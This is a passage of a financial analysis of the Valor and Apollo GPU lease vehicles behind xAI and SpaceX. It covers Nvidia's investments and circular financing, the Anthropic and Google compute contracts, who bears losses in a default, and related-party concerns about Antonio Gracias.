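The $5.7 billion figure includes purchases made with borrowed money. The vehicles borrowed $3.5 billion for every $1.9 billion of equity, so each dollar of equity made about $2.80 of purchases possible.

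In every case, Nvidia's gross profit on the chips covers its $2 billion investment. This partly supports the critics, because Nvidia can afford to fund a weak customer even if the investment becomes worthless. But most of the money came from other investors and lenders, who make no profit on the chips.

Nvidia's investment in xAI may have affected who got its chips more than how many it sold. SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that Nvidia had allocated chips to xAI before xAI had the money for them. GPUs were scarce, so another buyer would probably have taken them if xAI had failed to pay.

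Nvidia also took less risk than Lucent did. It bought equity and left most of the lending to Apollo and others, so it can lose its investment but not the full price of the chips.

Since then, though, Nvidia has moved closer to what Chanos described. *Nvidia AI Chips Pitched as Collateral in SpaceX Debt Deal* (Blake, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Nvidia formed partnerships with Apollo and five other financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. In some of those deals, Nvidia covers up to 25% of the chips' residual value. This promise to lenders helps customers buy Nvidia's chips on credit.

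The Valor leases predate this program, but SpaceX's December lease may be part of it. Four of the six firms are in the group behind that lease, though *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found nothing in the filings that settles the question.

### Is there real demand for the chips?

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before 2008, argued in November 2025 that real demand for AI was very small and that suppliers were funding almost all the customers. Nvidia replied in a memo that the companies it invests in earn most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia.

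In 2025, xAI was weak evidence for either side of the debate over circular financing, because it had little outside revenue from AI but many investors besides Nvidia. Better evidence came in 2026, when other companies began paying for its computing capacity.

| Tenant | Monthly payment | Contract runs to | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $3.1 billion at full delivery, expected in December 2026 | 2029 | Early April and late May 2027, for its two agreements |
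| Google | $920 million since October 2026 | June 2029 | About April 1, 2027 |

Anthropic's payments have grown a lot since the original agreement in May, which was for $1.25 billion a month. By June, that agreement covered about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at the two Memphis sites, and after the first three months either side could give 90 days' notice to end it. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares those terms with Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 26. The amended agreements are worth up to $120.5 billion, and neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement or March 2027 on the other.

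SpaceX is already receiving much of this money. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.0 billion. That quarterly sum is more than the roughly $4 billion that the three Valor leases cost in an average year.

Google's contract covers about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, as quoted by Robonomics in *SpaceX*, so Google pays about $8,400 a month for each. At $49,000 per processor, the estimate for the first cluster at Colossus 2, that rent would cover the purchase price in about six months, and Google can't leave before then.

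Google's chips may have cost more, and SpaceX also has to pay for power, staff and buildings. Even so, Google probably wouldn't pay this much unless it needed the capacity. Google reportedly owns about 6% of SpaceX, but overpaying would be a poor way to support that stake, since about 94% of the benefit would go to other shareholders.

Nvidia also funds some of the tenants. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. 龙's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光* lists a September 2026 headline about talks for Nvidia to invest up to another $10 billion in Anthropic's stock-market listing. 龙 also names Reflection AI as a SpaceX tenant. Nvidia led that start-up's $2 billion funding round in October 2025.

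So the circular financing extends beyond Nvidia, its chips and xAI. But $10 billion would cover only a little over three months of Anthropic's rent at the full rate. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers and its other investors, the largest of which include Amazon and Google.

These contracts show that companies want Nvidia's chips, but they are weaker evidence that xAI needed as many as it bought. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble using the first Colossus for Grok because the site mixed different generations of chips and its connections to data centers more than 10 miles away were too slow. Those problems did not directly affect Colossus 2, but Robonomics estimated after the Google deal that SpaceX had effectively rented out about 40% of the GPUs at Colossus 2 too.

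### Will the tenants stay?

The Valor leases run for about five years, into 2030 and 2031. Anthropic and Google can both leave in spring 2027.

Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short notice period, so it is not a sign that Anthropic doubted the deal. SpaceX then cited the notice period to US regulators as a reason it did not depend on the contracts and did not have to publish them. It added that it could easily find other customers because computing capacity was scarce. This argument was reasonable in June, but SpaceX has since come to rely on one customer for about a third of its revenue.

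Reports conflict on whether Anthropic's computing contracts with SpaceX will last. In November, the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 relayed an account of a meeting between Anthropic executives and analysts in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议据悉难以长久 马斯克秒回* (2026). According to that account, the contracts would not continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, but that he expected the opposite. Kowalski (2026) reports in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* that Musk has also said Google wants more capacity. The account of the meeting is secondhand, and Musk has an obvious interest in his version.

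According to its filings, Anthropic pays more for short-term capacity than for long-term capacity, so it has an incentive to leave Memphis. But Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes in *Anthropic, Amended* that the SpaceX agreements could end before replacement capacity arrives. Anthropic may well keep renting in Memphis until it does.

### Who loses if the payments stop?

xAI's subsidiary CTC would be the first to miss a payment. The Valor vehicle could then demand the money from whoever guaranteed the lease. If the guarantor paid, the vehicle's investors and lenders would lose nothing.

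If the guarantor could not pay, the vehicle would have to take back the chips and sell or re-lease them. In the earlier worked example, xAI still owes the vehicle about $3.0 billion after two years. If the vehicle repays its own $3.5 billion loan in equal monthly payments over five years at 7.375%, it would owe its lenders about $2.3 billion at that point, and the remaining $0.8 billion would belong to the fund's investors.

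| Chips sell for | Proceeds | Fund's investors lose | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% of purchase price | $3.0 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| 42% | $2.3 billion | $0.8 billion | Nothing |
| 30% | $1.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.6 billion |

Nvidia is one of the fund's investors. It would also lose a large customer, and the resold chips would compete with its new ones.

A default would probably coincide with low resale prices for the chips. SpaceX is most likely to have trouble paying if demand for AI computing falls, which would also lower the chips' resale value. A lender who assumes that two-year-old GPUs will hold their value is therefore partly assuming that SpaceX won't default.

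### How the risk moved to SpaceX

At first, only xAI backed the leases. According to SpaceX's 2025 accounts, X.AI Corp., another xAI company, guaranteed some of CTC's obligations under the first lease. This guarantee gave the vehicle little protection if xAI ran out of money.

The takeover in February 2026 changed this. Apollo's summary sheet for the second vehicle, published by the fund manager State Street, lists a guarantee from SpaceX. *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune article on the leases, describes SpaceX as guaranteeing all three, although the 2025 accounts name only X.AI Corp. as guarantor of the first.

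Roytburg took SpaceX's guarantee as a sign that xAI could not get such financing on its own credit. The first lease suggests it could, but at about 12.4% interest.

SpaceX also took on the other debts of X and xAI. It used the $20 billion bridge loan to repay them early, which cost nearly $1.2 billion in prepayment penalties. The holders of xAI's 12.5% notes had charged that high rate because xAI might not repay them. They got back everything they had lent nine months earlier, plus $518 million of the penalties, equal to 17% of their loan.

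The lenders who replaced them have a claim on SpaceX as a whole, so they take less risk, but SpaceX's shareholders now take more. xAI brought so much debt that the takeover put SpaceX in technical default on its own $1.5 billion credit line. SpaceX had not drawn on the line, and its banks waived the default on March 2.

The bridge loan is due in September 2027, but SpaceX can extend it to March 2028. SpaceX announced its first offering of unsecured notes partly to repay the loan, according to Newsquawk's *SpaceX (SPCX) announces inaugural offering of senior unsecured notes*. SpaceX reported $100.8 billion in cash on June 19, soon after going public. It had about $17.4 billion left to pay on the Valor leases at the end of April, so it is unlikely to default on them soon.

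SpaceX's shareholders could still lose a lot even without a default. If the tenants left and nobody replaced them, SpaceX would be paying for chips that earned nothing. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 SpaceX Update* (2026) attributes about $1 trillion of SpaceX's $2.5 trillion valuation at the time to AI, and calls that premium "real but fragile". Those who would lose money if it shrank include the Series E investors, Tesla's shareholders and anyone who bought SpaceX stock after the listing.

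### What lenders worried about in late 2026

Lenders still care about the chips, even with SpaceX behind the debt. In October 2026, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang called the company's chips the lowest-risk asset that could back a loan. He said they stay productive for seven or eight years, while most lenders assume four, as Blake reports.

Huang has an interest in the answer, and lenders have not relied on his figure. Under the December lease, SpaceX has to repay each batch in 4.75 years. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has about four and a half years to repay comparable loans, although it depreciates the equipment over six. In both cases the lenders expect their money back while the chips should still be useful.

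Interest rates also depend heavily on who is paying. CoreWeave pays about 7% on a loan backed by a contract with Meta, but 9% to 15% on loans it guarantees itself. SpaceX's rate of 8.28% is between the two. Cape Fear Advisors concludes that lenders set rates based on the company behind the equipment, which fits the fall in xAI's borrowing costs after the takeover.

SpaceX plans to put data centers in orbit, and lenders to the December deal feared they could never recover chips it had launched, according to *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, November 22, 2026). The article warned that the lease might not include a written promise to keep the chips on Earth. It also described the lease as "hell-or-high-water", meaning that SpaceX must keep paying whatever happens to the equipment. That protects lenders while SpaceX has money, but not if it runs out, which is when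 they would want the chips.

### Was the deal fair to SpaceX?

A separate objection concerns Antonio Gracias, a close friend of Musk who sits on SpaceX's board and runs Valor, the firm that collects the rent on the leases. SpaceX classifies the leases as related-party transactions, meaning deals with someone who has influence over the company.

Two governance and accounting experts criticized the arrangement in Roytburg's article. Nell Minow of ValueEdge Advisors called the leases "deeply troubling" and the worst related-party deal she had seen in four decades. Robert Willens of Columbia Business School noted that SpaceX says its terms with Tesla are no less favorable than an unrelated company would have offered, but makes no such statement about Valor. If SpaceX is overpaying, Willens said, some of the rent could be a "disguised dividend" to an insider.

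SpaceX discloses the dates of the leases, the total payments and Gracias's connection to both sides, but not whether he stayed out of the board's decisions on the leases. Neither SpaceX nor Valor responded to Fortune's request for comment.

The estimated interest rates are better evidence about the terms than the missing sentence, which doesn't prove that they were bad. xAI paid about the same rate on the first lease as on its notes, which outside investors had bought, so the lease rate looks like a market rate for xAI at the time.

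The second lease is harder to justify. It cost about 9.8%, even with SpaceX's guarantee, while the December lease from an Apollo affiliate cost 8.28%. The difference is about $200 million over five years on the $4.6 billion financed in the worked example. The December lease also leaves the chips' residual value with SpaceX. SpaceX's credit may have improved between the two deals, which would explain part of the difference in rates.

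The third lease raises the most questions. When CTC signed it in April 2026, SpaceX had just borrowed $20 billion from banks at 4.58%, so it probably had cheaper ways to buy chips. SpaceX has not disclosed what the equipment cost, so outsiders can't estimate the lease's interest rate.

Gracias also has a large stake in SpaceX, but it may do little to protect other shareholders if the company overpays the Valor fund. Bloomberg Law's *Gracias' Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026) puts the stake at 4%. Roytburg's figure of 7.3% is probably his share of Class A stock alone. At 4%, Gracias would bear only $8 million of a $200 million overpayment, while the fund's investors would receive the full $200 million. How much of that would reach Gracias depends on Valor's fees and on how much he put into the fund himself.
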